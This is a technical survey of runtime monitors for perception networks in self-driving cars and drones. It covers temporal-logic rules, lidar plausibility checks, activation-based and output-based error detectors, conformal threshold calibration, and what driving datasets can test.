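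Saxena and colleagues' program first searches the graph of the current scene for a part with the same kinds of objects and relations as the rule. If it finds one, it checks the distances and other values. The search is a subgraph isomorphism problem, which is NP-complete, so computing time can grow very steeply with the size of the graphs. They call their work a research preview and say that the search limits its use at runtime.

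The program returns "false" both when a distance is too small and when the scene contains no match, so an empty road fails the obstacle rule. A working monitor needs another condition to decide when each phase applies. The program also assumes that at most one part of the scene matches. With two oncoming cars, one 80 metres away and the other 20, it could match the distant car and return "true". The rule should apply to every oncoming car, and STPL can express this with the quantifier "for every object".

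Each new word in such a rule, such as "holding" or "dropping" for a robot arm, may need another detector. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* avoids this by using embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes so that similar images get similar lists. The engineer supplies reference images of, for example, a gripper that isn't holding anything. The predicate is true when the distance $d$ between the current embedding and the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold $\epsilon$, so its robustness is $\epsilon-d$. If the threshold is 0.409 and the distances in four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, the robustness is positive in the first three frames and about −0.02 in the last. A rule that the predicate must always be true is therefore violated in the last frame, when the gripper has grasped the object.

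Engineers must set the threshold from labelled examples. In a simulation of a small car steering towards a goal, one threshold gave a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.87. A more cautious one raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79. On real recordings of robot arms, the monitor reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model. These recordings covered only five tasks, and none of the experiments involved road traffic or drones. The method also works only if the encoder places the relevant situations far enough apart, and its predicates are hard for people to interpret.

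### Verdicts about an unseen future

During operation the trace is incomplete, so the verdict is often "unknown". A monitor can represent this uncertainty as an interval of possible robustness values. In the pedestrian example, every unseen margin must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, because confidence runs from 0 to 1. After frame 2, the final value of "always" can be anything from −0.5 to 0.24, so the verdict is unknown. After frame 3, it must lie between −0.5 and −0.09. The whole interval is negative, so the monitor can report a violation without waiting for frame 4.

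Besset, Dit Sandretto and Tillet (2025), in *Real-Time Guaranteed Monitoring for a Drone Using Interval Analysis*, similarly use intervals to check a drone's possible trajectories against STL formulas. Their truth values are also intervals, so the result is undetermined when the bounded uncertainties allow a formula to be either true or false. The monitor in the work on embeddings cannot return "unknown" and treats the trace so far as complete. This is fine for "always" but not for "eventually", because the monitor would report a violation of "eventually reach the goal" from the first frame until the robot arrived.

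Bounded windows ensure that a verdict comes by a known time. If a rule looks one second ahead, the monitor may have to wait one second, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres. Rules about the past avoid this wait. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses a form of STL whose operators look only backwards, so the monitor can compute the value at every step from a limited stretch of history. But rewriting a rule like "the car must slow down within one second of the warning" to look backwards doesn't remove the delay, because the monitor would check whether the car has slowed down since a warning one second ago.

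PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, checks perception rules frame by frame. Its logic, Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, extends Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) with spatial operators. Each rule has a history (the number of past frames it needs) and a horizon (the number of future frames), which together determine the size of the tool's buffer. At ten frames a second, a rule that covers the past second needs the current frame and the ten before it. The rule that an object keeps its class until it disappears has no fixed limit on the number of frames it covers, but a monitor written for that rule alone would need to store only one class for each visible object.

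The first rule that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested requires detections to be consistent between frames. If the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7. The condition about edges prevents false alarms when an object comes into view from the side. However, a pedestrian can also appear in the middle of the image by stepping out from behind a parked car. If the detector's confidence is immediately above 0.8, the rule raises an alarm about a correct detection of a pedestrian whom the car must not ignore.

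Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the CARLA driving simulator and measured its computing time. The consistency rule took 7 microseconds per frame with an average of two objects, 14 with five, and 540 with ten. At ten frames a second, even 540 microseconds is only about half a per cent of the time available for each frame. But the time rose almost 40-fold between five and ten objects. A rule that compares two objects has to check 25 pairs among five objects and 100 among ten, which would explain only a fourfold increase. Three measurements are too few to predict how long the rule would take at a crowded crossing.

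The number of object variables affects a monitor's computing time more than the length of the formula does. With $n$ objects in a frame and $k$ variables, a monitor may have to check $n^k$ combinations, which is 125 for five objects and three variables. The STPL monitor that Hekmatnejad and colleagues built works on recordings, and its computing time can also grow with the square of the recording's length, even for a restricted set of formulas. Monitoring STPL formulas without that restriction is PSPACE-hard, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

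### Stream equations on aircraft

Engineers of unmanned aircraft often write monitors as equations instead of logical formulas. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) introduces one such language, RTLola, with a problem in which an aircraft has to detect and avoid other traffic. The equations turn input streams, such as sensor readings, into output streams, such as averages and alarms. In ordinary mathematical notation, a monitor that raises an alarm after three successive frames with low confidence could be

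$$n_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p_t \ge 0.5\\ n_{t-1}+1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \text{alarm}_t = (n_t \ge 3)$$

with $n_0=0$. For the four frames of the pedestrian example, $n$ is 0, 0, 1 and 0, so there is no alarm. The monitor only has to remember one number, however long the flight lasts.

Flight computers have little memory to spare, so engineers want to know before take-off how much a monitor will need. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) reports on tests of Lola, the language from which RTLola developed, with unmanned aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In these tests, specifications that a monitor can evaluate efficiently were sufficient for use in flight. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues worked with the same family of aircraft. Their tools analyse a specification for contradictions and resource use,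 then translate it into a circuit on a configurable chip.

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes monitors for electric aircraft made by the German manufacturer Volocopter. The team used RTLola for log analysis, hardware- and software-in-the-loop tests, and test flights. They kept the requirements separate from the monitor's connections to the aircraft, because the requirements stayed stable during development while the connections kept changing. The work is good evidence that stream monitors fit into aircraft development. It provides little evidence about monitoring learned perception, although the equations would work just as well on a network's confidence scores as on altimeter readings.

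### Errors that satisfy every rule

A false detection can satisfy every consistency rule described so far. Suppose a network mistakes a shadow on the road for a pedestrian and reports it in every frame with a confidence of 0.9, where a stationary person would appear. The detection keeps the same class and identity number, its boxes overlap from frame to frame, and its confidence never falls below 0.5.

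A pedestrian whom the network misses in every frame is more dangerous, because a rule that begins "for every object" then has no object to check and the trace satisfies it automatically. Traffic rules have the same weakness when the monitor checks them on the network's output. If the network misses an obstacle, the scene graph has no node for it, so the condition that should activate the distance rule never becomes true. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about traditional safety monitors, which check a vehicle's decisions but often not its perception.

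Consistency rules work best when a network's errors are independent from one frame to the next. If the network missed a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, independently each time, it would miss five frames in a row only once in 100,000 attempts, and a consistency rule would usually catch the gaps. But many errors have a cause that persists, such as fog or unusual clothing, and the network then makes the same mistake in every frame, which a consistency rule can't detect. These rules are therefore useful against flicker, tracker swaps and changes of class like those in Tempe, but they are not evidence that a stable detection is correct.

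The best way to catch a false detection is to write a rule that checks it against data that does not come from the network. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest checking that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. If the network mistakes a shadow for an object, the box contains no points above the ground, because a shadow has no height. A monitor that ignores ground points therefore finds the box empty and can reject it. The rule should use the raw points rather than a second network's detections, which would also be learned and have their own errors.

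This check needs an exception for hidden cars. A good tracker keeps a box for a car that has passed behind a truck, even though the box contains no lidar points. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore allow an empty box for a car hidden behind another car. This prevents false alarms, but the check also misses a falsely detected car that happens to lie behind a real vehicle.

Finding missed objects requires the reverse rule, that every raised group of lidar points on the road must lie inside some box. This rule is more likely to cause false alarms, since spray, leaves and plastic bags can also reflect laser pulses. It does not help if heavy fog blinds both the lidar and the camera.

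Physical plausibility gives further checks. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention that objects should not "teleport" between frames. A pedestrian who moves 5 metres in a tenth of a second would be travelling at 180 kilometres per hour, so the detector or the tracker must be wrong. A stationary ghost passes this check too, but its size may give it away if another sensor measures the distance. For a simple camera,

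$$\text{height} = \frac{\text{height of the box in pixels}\times\text{distance}}{\text{focal length in pixels}}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 9 metres away that fills a bounding box 200 pixels tall is 1.8 metres tall. If the lidar measures the distance as 30 metres instead, the object is 6 metres tall, so it isn't a pedestrian, though it may be a picture of a person on a billboard.

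The table compares these rules on the two persistent errors.

| Rule | Ghost in every frame | Real pedestrian missed in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stays at or above 0.5 | Not caught | Not caught |
| Class stays the same | Not caught | Not caught |
| Boxes overlap from frame to frame | Not caught | Not caught |
| Every box contains a raised lidar point | Caught if the space is empty and in view | Not caught |
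| Every raised group of lidar points lies in a box | Not caught | Caught if the lidar detects the person |
| Height fits the distance measured by lidar | Caught if the size is wrong | Not caught |

If the network labels a pedestrian as a traffic sign in every frame, none of the six rules catches the error, because the class never changes and the box is the right size and contains lidar points.

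## How can a monitor detect errors that no written rule describes?

Engineers cannot write a rule for every way a network may misread a scene, but they can fit a monitor to data. The monitor stores a description of cases that went well and rejects anything that differs too much from it. Developers usually have few examples of the failures they want to catch, so they build the description from the network's training images.

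### Three boundaries around a network

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Mathieu Dario and colleagues separate three ways in which an image can be a problem. Take a car whose designers specified dry roads in daylight:

- An image taken at night is outside the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD monitor can reject it with a clock or a light sensor. It checks written conditions, as the altitude monitor did, so engineers can verify and certify it.
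- A daylight image of an overturned truck is out-of-distribution (OOD) if every truck in the training images stood on its wheels. It is still inside the ODD, because the designers' conditions are about light and weather.
- An ordinary daylight street in which the network misses a pedestrian is out-of-model-scope (OMS). Nothing about the image is unusual, but this network gets it wrong.

The model scope has an exact definition. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, the scope is

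$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect OMS monitor rejects exactly the images outside it. The distribution of the training data has no such sharp edge. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The network's accuracy was 93.7 per cent on the originals and fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent as the images got brighter. Nobody can say at which of these steps the images stopped belonging to the distribution.

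Familiar images and correctly handled images overlap a good deal, but they are not the same. Four of the photographs show all the combinations.

| Photograph | Network's answer | Perfect OOD monitor | Perfect OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, unaltered | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| A frog, unaltered | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| A cat, heavily brightened | Right | Rejects | Accepts |
| A dog, brightened until the network calls it a plane | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |

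Researchers use the terms OOD and OMS in two ways. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they read. A monitor that reads only the image is an OOD monitor, and one that reads the network's activations or output is an OMS monitor, because a strange activation may come from either a strange image or the network's misreading of a normal one. Under this newer scheme, many methods published as OOD detectors are OMS monitors. Guérin and colleagues use the terms for two ways of scoring the same monitor, by counting either the unfamiliar images it rejects or the wrong answers it rejects.

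### Monitors that read only the image

The simplest learned monitor compares a few statistics of each image with those of the training images. Dario and colleagues adapted theirs from a method that Torens and colleagues published in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Compute the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges for every training image.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of each property. They use the beta distribution, which suits quantities between 0 and 1.
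3. Set limits for each property at extreme quantiles, for example so that 1 per cent of the curve lies beyond a limit.
4. During operation, compute the same four properties and reject the image if any of them is outside its limits.

Each added property raises the false alarm rate. If the limits for each property exclude 1 per cent of ordinary images at each end, and the four properties vary independently, the monitor rejects $1-0.98^4$, or nearly 8 per cent, of ordinary images. The monitor also does not measure what an image shows, so it can miss a deer on the road, which barely changes the image's brightness or the amount of edges in it.

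An autoencoder analyzes the image in more detail. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list.

1. Train the autoencoder on the same images as the perception network, so that it learns to rebuild them well.
2. Measure the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original pixels $x_i$ and the rebuilt pixels $\hat{x}_i$:

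$$e(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

3. Choose a threshold from the errors on familiar images.
4. During operation, reject any image whose error is above the threshold.

If an autoencoder rebuilds three pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean squared error is about 0.007. If it rebuilds them as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the error is about 0.107. Designers hope that an autoencoder trained without images of overturned trucks will rebuild such an image badly, producing a large error.

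Ferreira and colleagues consider autoencoders more likely than simple statistics to detect unfamiliar content, but warn that the autoencoder and the perception network may generalise differently. An autoencoder that has learned to copy edges and textures might reconstruct the overturned truck quite well, and the monitor would then accept an image that the perception network cannot handle. The reverse also happens, when the autoencoder poorly reconstructs a pattern of leaves that makes no difference to the perception network.

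### Monitors that read activations

A monitor inside the network avoids this mismatch because it records how the perception network itself responds to each image. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative, so each neuron is either on or off for a given image. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) represents these on/off states as a row of zeros and ones.

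1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each category, store the on-off patterns that occur in a layer close to the output.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ neurons. This number of differing positions is the Hamming distance. With $\gamma=1$, the stored pattern 001 also brings in 101, 011 and 000.
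4. During operation, look up the pattern of the new image among those stored for the category that the network has just predicted, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

The tests used handwritten digits and German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign. The following counts per 10,000 images are converted from the reported percentages.

| Test | $\gamma$ | Alarms | Alarms on wrong answers |
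|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 | 82 |
| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 3,292 | 333 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 1,500 | 292 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 708 | 291 |
| Stop sign | 3 | 458 | 250 |

The paper emphasises that alarms become more trustworthy as the tolerance $\gamma$ grows. For digits, the share of alarms on wrong answers rises from 11 to 32 per cent, but the share of the network's errors that the monitor catches falls from 69 to 16 per cent. The network makes 119 errors per 10,000 images. The trade-off is much better for the stop sign, where raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 removes about 2,500 false alarms and only 42 correct ones. The right tolerance evidently depends on the network and the task, and Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka choose it by trying increasing values on labelled images not used for training.

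The paper also claims a "sure guarantee" for this monitor, meaning that every pattern it reports as unseen really is new. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the network made an error. At $\gamma=2$, two thirds of the alarms on digits concerned correct answers.

On-off patterns throw away how strongly each neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep this information by recording ranges:

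1. Run the training images through the network and keep the activations of a chosen layer for correctly classified images, separately for each category.
2. Divide the activations of each category into clusters of nearby points.
3. Draw the smallest box around each cluster by storing the lowest and highest value of every neuron.
4. During operation, accept the network's answer if the activations fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted category. Otherwise reject it.

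Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the network correctly recognised three pedestrians, with activations (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1.5, 2.5). Without clustering, the box runs from 1 to 2 for the first neuron and from 2 to 3 for the second. If a new image that the network classifies as a pedestrian gives (2.4, 2.5), the monitor rejects it because 2.4 is more than 2. If another gives (1, 3), the monitor accepts it because both values are within range, even though the point is in an empty corner of the box. In the training data the two neurons rose together, and no pedestrian combined a low value of the first with a high value of the second.

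Clustering removes the empty corner. If the algorithm puts (1, 2) in one cluster and the other two points in a second, the second box runs from 1.5 to 2 on the first axis and from 2.5 to 3 on the second. The first box is a single point, so the engineer widens both boxes by 0.1 on every side. The point (1, 3) is now outside both boxes, but (1.25, 2.25) is too, even though it lies exactly halfway between two correctly recognised pedestrians. Using more, smaller boxes catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, and only more training data eases this trade-off.

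Henzinger and colleagues' program adds clusters until another one no longer improves the fit by much. The boxes were too tight for the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per category, so the researchers used coarser clustering and enlarged the boxes by 10 per cent.

Boxes also take little time and memory. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, however many training images there are. The box monitor took about 2 seconds for 10,000 images while watching four layers of a digit network. A monitor that stored on-off patterns took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons, and on another network it ran out of memory with 84 neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka had avoided that problem by monitoring only the quarter of those neurons that most influenced the answer.

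Boxes remain in use even though other shapes fit the data more closely. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which add diagonal edges and can cut off empty corners. Octagons took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes, and using boxes in four layers gave more detections and fewer false alarms than using octagons in one. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chooses boxes over more complicated polyhedra, partly because polyhedra take more memory to store and more time to check.

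Another way to deal with the corner is to measure distance instead of drawing a boundary. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation vector $x$ from the average $\mu$ takes account of how the neurons vary together, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Suppose the average is (1.5, 2.5), both neurons have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 3) then has a distance of about 1, while the empty corner (1, 3) has a distance of about 4.5, although both are the same straight-line distance from the average.

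This method assumes that activations follow a bell curve. If a single neuron's activations do, about 0.3 per cent of them lie more than three standard deviations from the average. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a safer basis because it holds for any distribution. But it guarantees only that at most 11 per cent of values lie outside those limits, so an engineer who wants the same low rate of false alarms has to set much wider limits.

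Checking many neurons one by one also causes false alarms. With 84 independent neurons and limits at three standard deviations, 22 per cent of ordinary images would break at least one limit. Hashemi and colleagues, whose work the tutorial describes, therefore let a few neurons break their limits before the monitor reports anything. With two violations allowed, the rate in this example drops to about 0.2 per cent. Real neurons are not independent, so an engineer has to measure the rate rather than calculate it.

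### Monitors that read the output

The softmax monitor is the simplest. It rejects a network's answer if the largest softmax value is below a threshold, such as 0.9. Its weakness is that networks can be overconfident, as the clothing pictures showed. Henzinger and colleagues found the same when they trained a network on three kinds of clothing and showed it a fourth. The network tended to assign the new items to one of the known categories with near certainty.

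Energy scores, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, use information that softmax discards. The monitor computes

$$s(x)=\log\sum_j e^{x_j}$$

from the raw scores $x_j$ and rejects the image if the result is too low. (Liu and colleagues call $-s$ the energy.) Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 2.4, while −8, −9 and −10 give −7.6. Softmax returns the same 0.67 for the top category in both cases. The energy score thus reacts when the network finds little evidence for any of its categories.

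The energy score stays high when the network assigns high scores to two classes at once. Raw scores of 10, 10 and 0 give an energy score of 10.7, which suggests a familiar object, even though the largest softmax value is only 0.5. The energy score is therefore a natural choice for detecting unfamiliar objects, and softmax for detecting ambiguous ones.

Neither score helps if the network is simply sure of a wrong answer. Monte Carlo dropout tries to find out how stable the answer is. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons, so that the network does not come to depend on any single one. Developers normally stop doing this after training, but here they continue:

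1. Run the same image through the network several times, with different neurons switched off each time.
2. Average the results to get the answer.
3. Compute how much the results vary, for example with the standard deviation.
4. Reject the answer if they vary too much.

If five runs give a pedestrian probabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.01. If the runs instead give 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The method works with any existing network trained with dropout, and the landing drone's monitor uses it.

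Running the network five times with dropout takes about five times as long as running it once, unless the hardware can do the runs in parallel. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that practical methods for estimating uncertainty are so far either too slow for real-time use or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. Dropout also cannot reveal an error that the whole network shares. If every training image of a person in a certain costume had the wrong label, all five runs would produce that wrong label.

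### Vision-language models as monitors

The monitors described so far learned what is normal from the perception network's training images. A vision-language model learns from a very large collection of images with text, so it may recognise things that the perception network's training images never included. To use one as a monitor, engineers can have it measure how well the current image matches written descriptions, such as "a clear road" and "an animal on the road", and raise an alarm if a description of an abnormal scene matches best. Or they can ask it a question about the image.

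Monitors that interpret the scene are attractive because a person can state the concern in words. For example, when a truck carries a set of traffic lights, each object is familiar, its pixels look normal, and the detector correctly identifies the traffic lights, but the car should not obey them. A monitor has to interpret the scene to detect the problem.

There is much less evidence that such models are accurate enough. In the 2026 experiments with embeddings on robot arms, a small vision-language model scored less than half as high as the specialised monitor. Larger models may well do better, but they also take longer to answer, and several seconds is too long to determine whether the object ahead of a car is a person. They look better suited to less urgent questions, such as whether the car has entered roadworks. A vision-language model is also a learned component that makes errors, so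 developers have to calibrate and test it like any other monitor.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal calibration

Most of these monitors produce a score, and the engineer has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold so that the false alarm rate has a known limit. It works for any score that is higher for more unusual inputs, such as reconstruction error, Mahalanobis distance or the spread of predictions under dropout.

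1. Collect $n$ images that played no part in training and that the network handles correctly, for example 99.
2. Compute the monitor's score for each and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of good outputs that the monitor may reject, for example 5 per cent, and compute

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.95\rceil=95$$

4. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold and reject any new output with a higher one.

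This result holds for any shape of distribution. If the new score comes from the same source as the 99 old ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it takes one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

Stricter limits need more images. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, $n$ has to be at least 999, because with fewer images the formula requires a score beyond the largest one collected. The 5 per cent rejection rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and a particular set of 99 images could easily produce a monitor that rejects 3 or 7 per cent of good outputs.

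This calibration limits false alarms but not missed errors. An engineer who cares more about misses can calibrate on 99 images that the network gets wrong and reject every output that scores at or above the fifth smallest score. A new error then has a 5 per cent chance of going undetected. But the monitor might reject half of all good outputs, and the 5 per cent figure holds only for errors that resemble those 99.

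Both versions depend on exchangeability, which means that the old and new scores would be just as probable in any other order. Driving breaks this condition in at least two ways. First, successive video frames are nearly identical, so 99 frames from one sunny drive are closer to one observation than to 99. Taking a single frame from each of 99 drives helps. Second, conditions change. If all 99 drives took place in summer, a score from the first snowy day does not come from the same source, and the 5 per cent no longer applies. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the unfamiliar images that an OOD monitor is meant to catch.

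Even when exchangeability holds, the limit applies to all images together. Suppose one image in ten comes from a tunnel. A monitor that rejects 1 per cent of good outputs outside tunnels and 41 per cent inside them still rejects only 5 per cent overall. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating separately for tunnels if they have enough tunnel images.

Conformal methods also work with rules written in signal temporal logic. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor by Lindemann and colleagues that predicts how a run will continue and calculates whether, with at least a chosen probability, the whole run will satisfy a formula. A 2026 overview by Dario and colleagues cites 2025 work that applies conformal prediction to runway detection.

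### Should monitors look for unfamiliar images at all?

Most research on learned monitors has measured how well they recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should instead be judged on how well they detect a model's wrong answers, because those are what endanger people. They ran a large experiment to show how much the difference matters.

They started from three standard sets of small images, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers, and paired each with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Three of the nine contained unknown categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are slight alterations meant to make the network fail. Testing the 27 combinations on two network designs gave 54 test cases, on which they compared six monitors, including ones based on boxes, Mahalanobis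 distance, softmax scores and energy scores.

The researchers knew which images were out-of-distribution (OOD), so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it missed. For unknown categories, its median recall on the network's errors was below 0.93, so in most cases it missed more than 7 per cent of them. For altered images and attacks, recall was even lower, and the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

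The figure of 7 per cent probably makes OOD detection look better than it would on a road, where unfamiliar images are much rarer than in such a test. Suppose a network errs on 63 of 1,000 familiar images, as the CIFAR10 network did, and on every image from an unknown category, as it must. If the test adds 1,000 images from unknown categories, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,063 errors, or 94 per cent. If the test adds only 10, the detector catches 10 of 73, or 14 per cent.

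The choice of target also changed which monitor looked best. Boxes caught clearly more errors than the other five methods, but they did not stand out when the testers counted OOD images. The other five methods each need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues used the one that gave the best F1 score in hindsight. An engineer does not know that threshold in advance, so these five would probably do worse in practice.

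They also tested whether a monitor should learn from training images that the network gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these images stretched the monitor's boxes because they lay far from the rest of their categories. Leaving out such images raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The gain is small but has no drawback, and Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka had already left such images out, as had Henzinger and colleagues. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also scores monitors by the network's errors, because this avoids defining what counts as OOD.

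Defenders of OOD detection can reasonably point to unknown categories. If a network can recognize only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, any label it gives a deer is wrong, so detecting the OOD image also detects the error. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most research in the field is about this case. It also offers a wider definition, under which the detector looks for images to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The "cannot" part is close to OMS detection, while "does not want to" leaves the designers to decide where the boundary lies.

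The stronger argument for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is precaution, because a developer's tests provide evidence only about conditions like those tested. Dario and colleagues accept that an OOD monitor will reject some images the network would have handled well, and consider this tolerable when the disturbance is rare. They also found that monitors inside the network can fail along with it. In their runway experiment, the heaviest image noise made the detector wrong on 82 per cent of images. A box monitor rejected only 13 per cent of all images, while monitors using the four image statistics rejected every one.

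The dispute was still going on in 2025, as the title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* indicates. Engineers can resolve much of it by separating how they measure a monitor from how they decide where to use the network. Guérin and colleagues are right about measurement, since a monitor that recognises every unfamiliar image may still miss most errors. But if a team has tested its landing drone only in summer, and the network happens to label the first few snowy fields correctly, an OMS score would count each rejection of those fields as a false alarm. The team would have no evidence yet that the network will recognise a road under snow.

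## Which properties can driving datasets test?

Teams usually test a monitor on recorded drives before putting it in a vehicle. Universities and companies publish such recordings with labels that people have added, such as a box around every car. The labels limit what a team can test, because a program cannot compare a detector's output with something nobody labelled.

### What the labels contain

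Four datasets come up often in this field.

| Dataset | Recordings | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Drives in and around Karlsruhe, with 7,481 labelled images for object detection | Boxes in the image and in three dimensions; tracks in a separate set of videos |
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore | Three-dimensional boxes and tracks, twice a second; maps |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds in the original release | Boxes in the image and in three dimensions, with tracks, ten times a second |
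| BDD100K | 100,000 videos of 40 seconds from the United States | Boxes, lane markings and drivable area in one image per video; tracks for about 2,000 videos; no lidar |

**Bounding-box labels** are enough to check for missed objects and ghosts. A program pairs each detection with a label if their intersection-over-union is high enough, for example 0.5. It then counts each unpaired label as a missed object and each unpaired detection as a ghost.

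The team still has to decide which objects the classifier must recognise. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether these should include every object within lidar range or only those above a certain size in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall is 40 pixels high at 45 metres. If the rule ignores anything smaller, the detector can miss every pedestrian of that height who is further away without breaking it. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers those 45 metres in just over three seconds.

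False detections are harder to count than missed objects because the labels may be incomplete. Among road users, Waymo labels only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so correctly detecting a dog on the road counts as a false detection.

**Tracks** link the bounding boxes of the same object over time. They let a program measure how long a detector misses a pedestrian, or how often a tracker swaps the identities of two people. BDD100K is by far the largest of the four datasets by hours of video, but most of its videos lack the labels needed for either check.

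**Three-dimensional positions** allow checks on distance and on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car ahead is 30 metres away in one frame and 29 metres away a tenth of a second later, the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the time to collision is 2.9 seconds. This calculation is sensitive to small errors in the labels. An error of 20 centimetres in the second position changes the closing speed to 8 or 12 metres per second, and the time to collision to 3.7 or 2.4 seconds. Measuring over half a second reduces the error in the speed to 0.4 metres per second, but the result responds more slowly to sudden braking.

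Testing lane rules requires **maps**. A program can use a map's lane positions to check whether a car has crossed into the opposing lane, while bounding boxes alone only give the car's position relative to other objects.

Some properties need no labels, because they compare a detector's outputs with each other. Labels are still useful for checking whether the resulting alarms are correct.

### A cyclist in KITTI

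In 2018 the developers of Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), a language for rules about detected objects, tried it on KITTI, as Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020) describe in the patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*. They ran the SqueezeDet detector on a recording in which the car follows a cyclist. The car needs the right category to predict how the cyclist will move, so they required the detector, after reporting a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, to keep reporting the same object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames.

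The recording violates the requirement because in frames 84 and 85 the detector reports no cyclist, but reports a pedestrian where the cyclist is. Fainekos and colleagues then relaxed the requirement for cars whose motion prediction can tolerate such a change of label. The relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian with a probability above 0.6 whose box is centred less than 40 pixels from where the cyclist was. The recording satisfies this version.

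Whether the relaxed rule is acceptable depends on the motion prediction, because a pedestrian walks about 3 metres in two seconds, while a cyclist at 18 kilometres per hour covers 10. The relaxed rule can also hold for the wrong reason if a real pedestrian on the pavement is within 40 pixels of a cyclist the detector has lost.

TQTL's quality value is a kind of robustness value, and the monitor sets it to minus infinity when the category is wrong, so the original rule gives the same result for one wrong frame as for five. The monitor also does this when the object is absent, so a cyclist who rides out of the picture within five frames causes a violation even if the detector has made no mistake.

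Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* that this requirement needs no ground truth. A team could therefore check it on thousands of hours of unlabelled video. However, the experiment relied on people to match the objects between frames, and a vehicle would need a tracker to do this. The published result covers one recording and gives no count of violations, so it shows that the rule can find a real error but not how often SqueezeDet makes that error.

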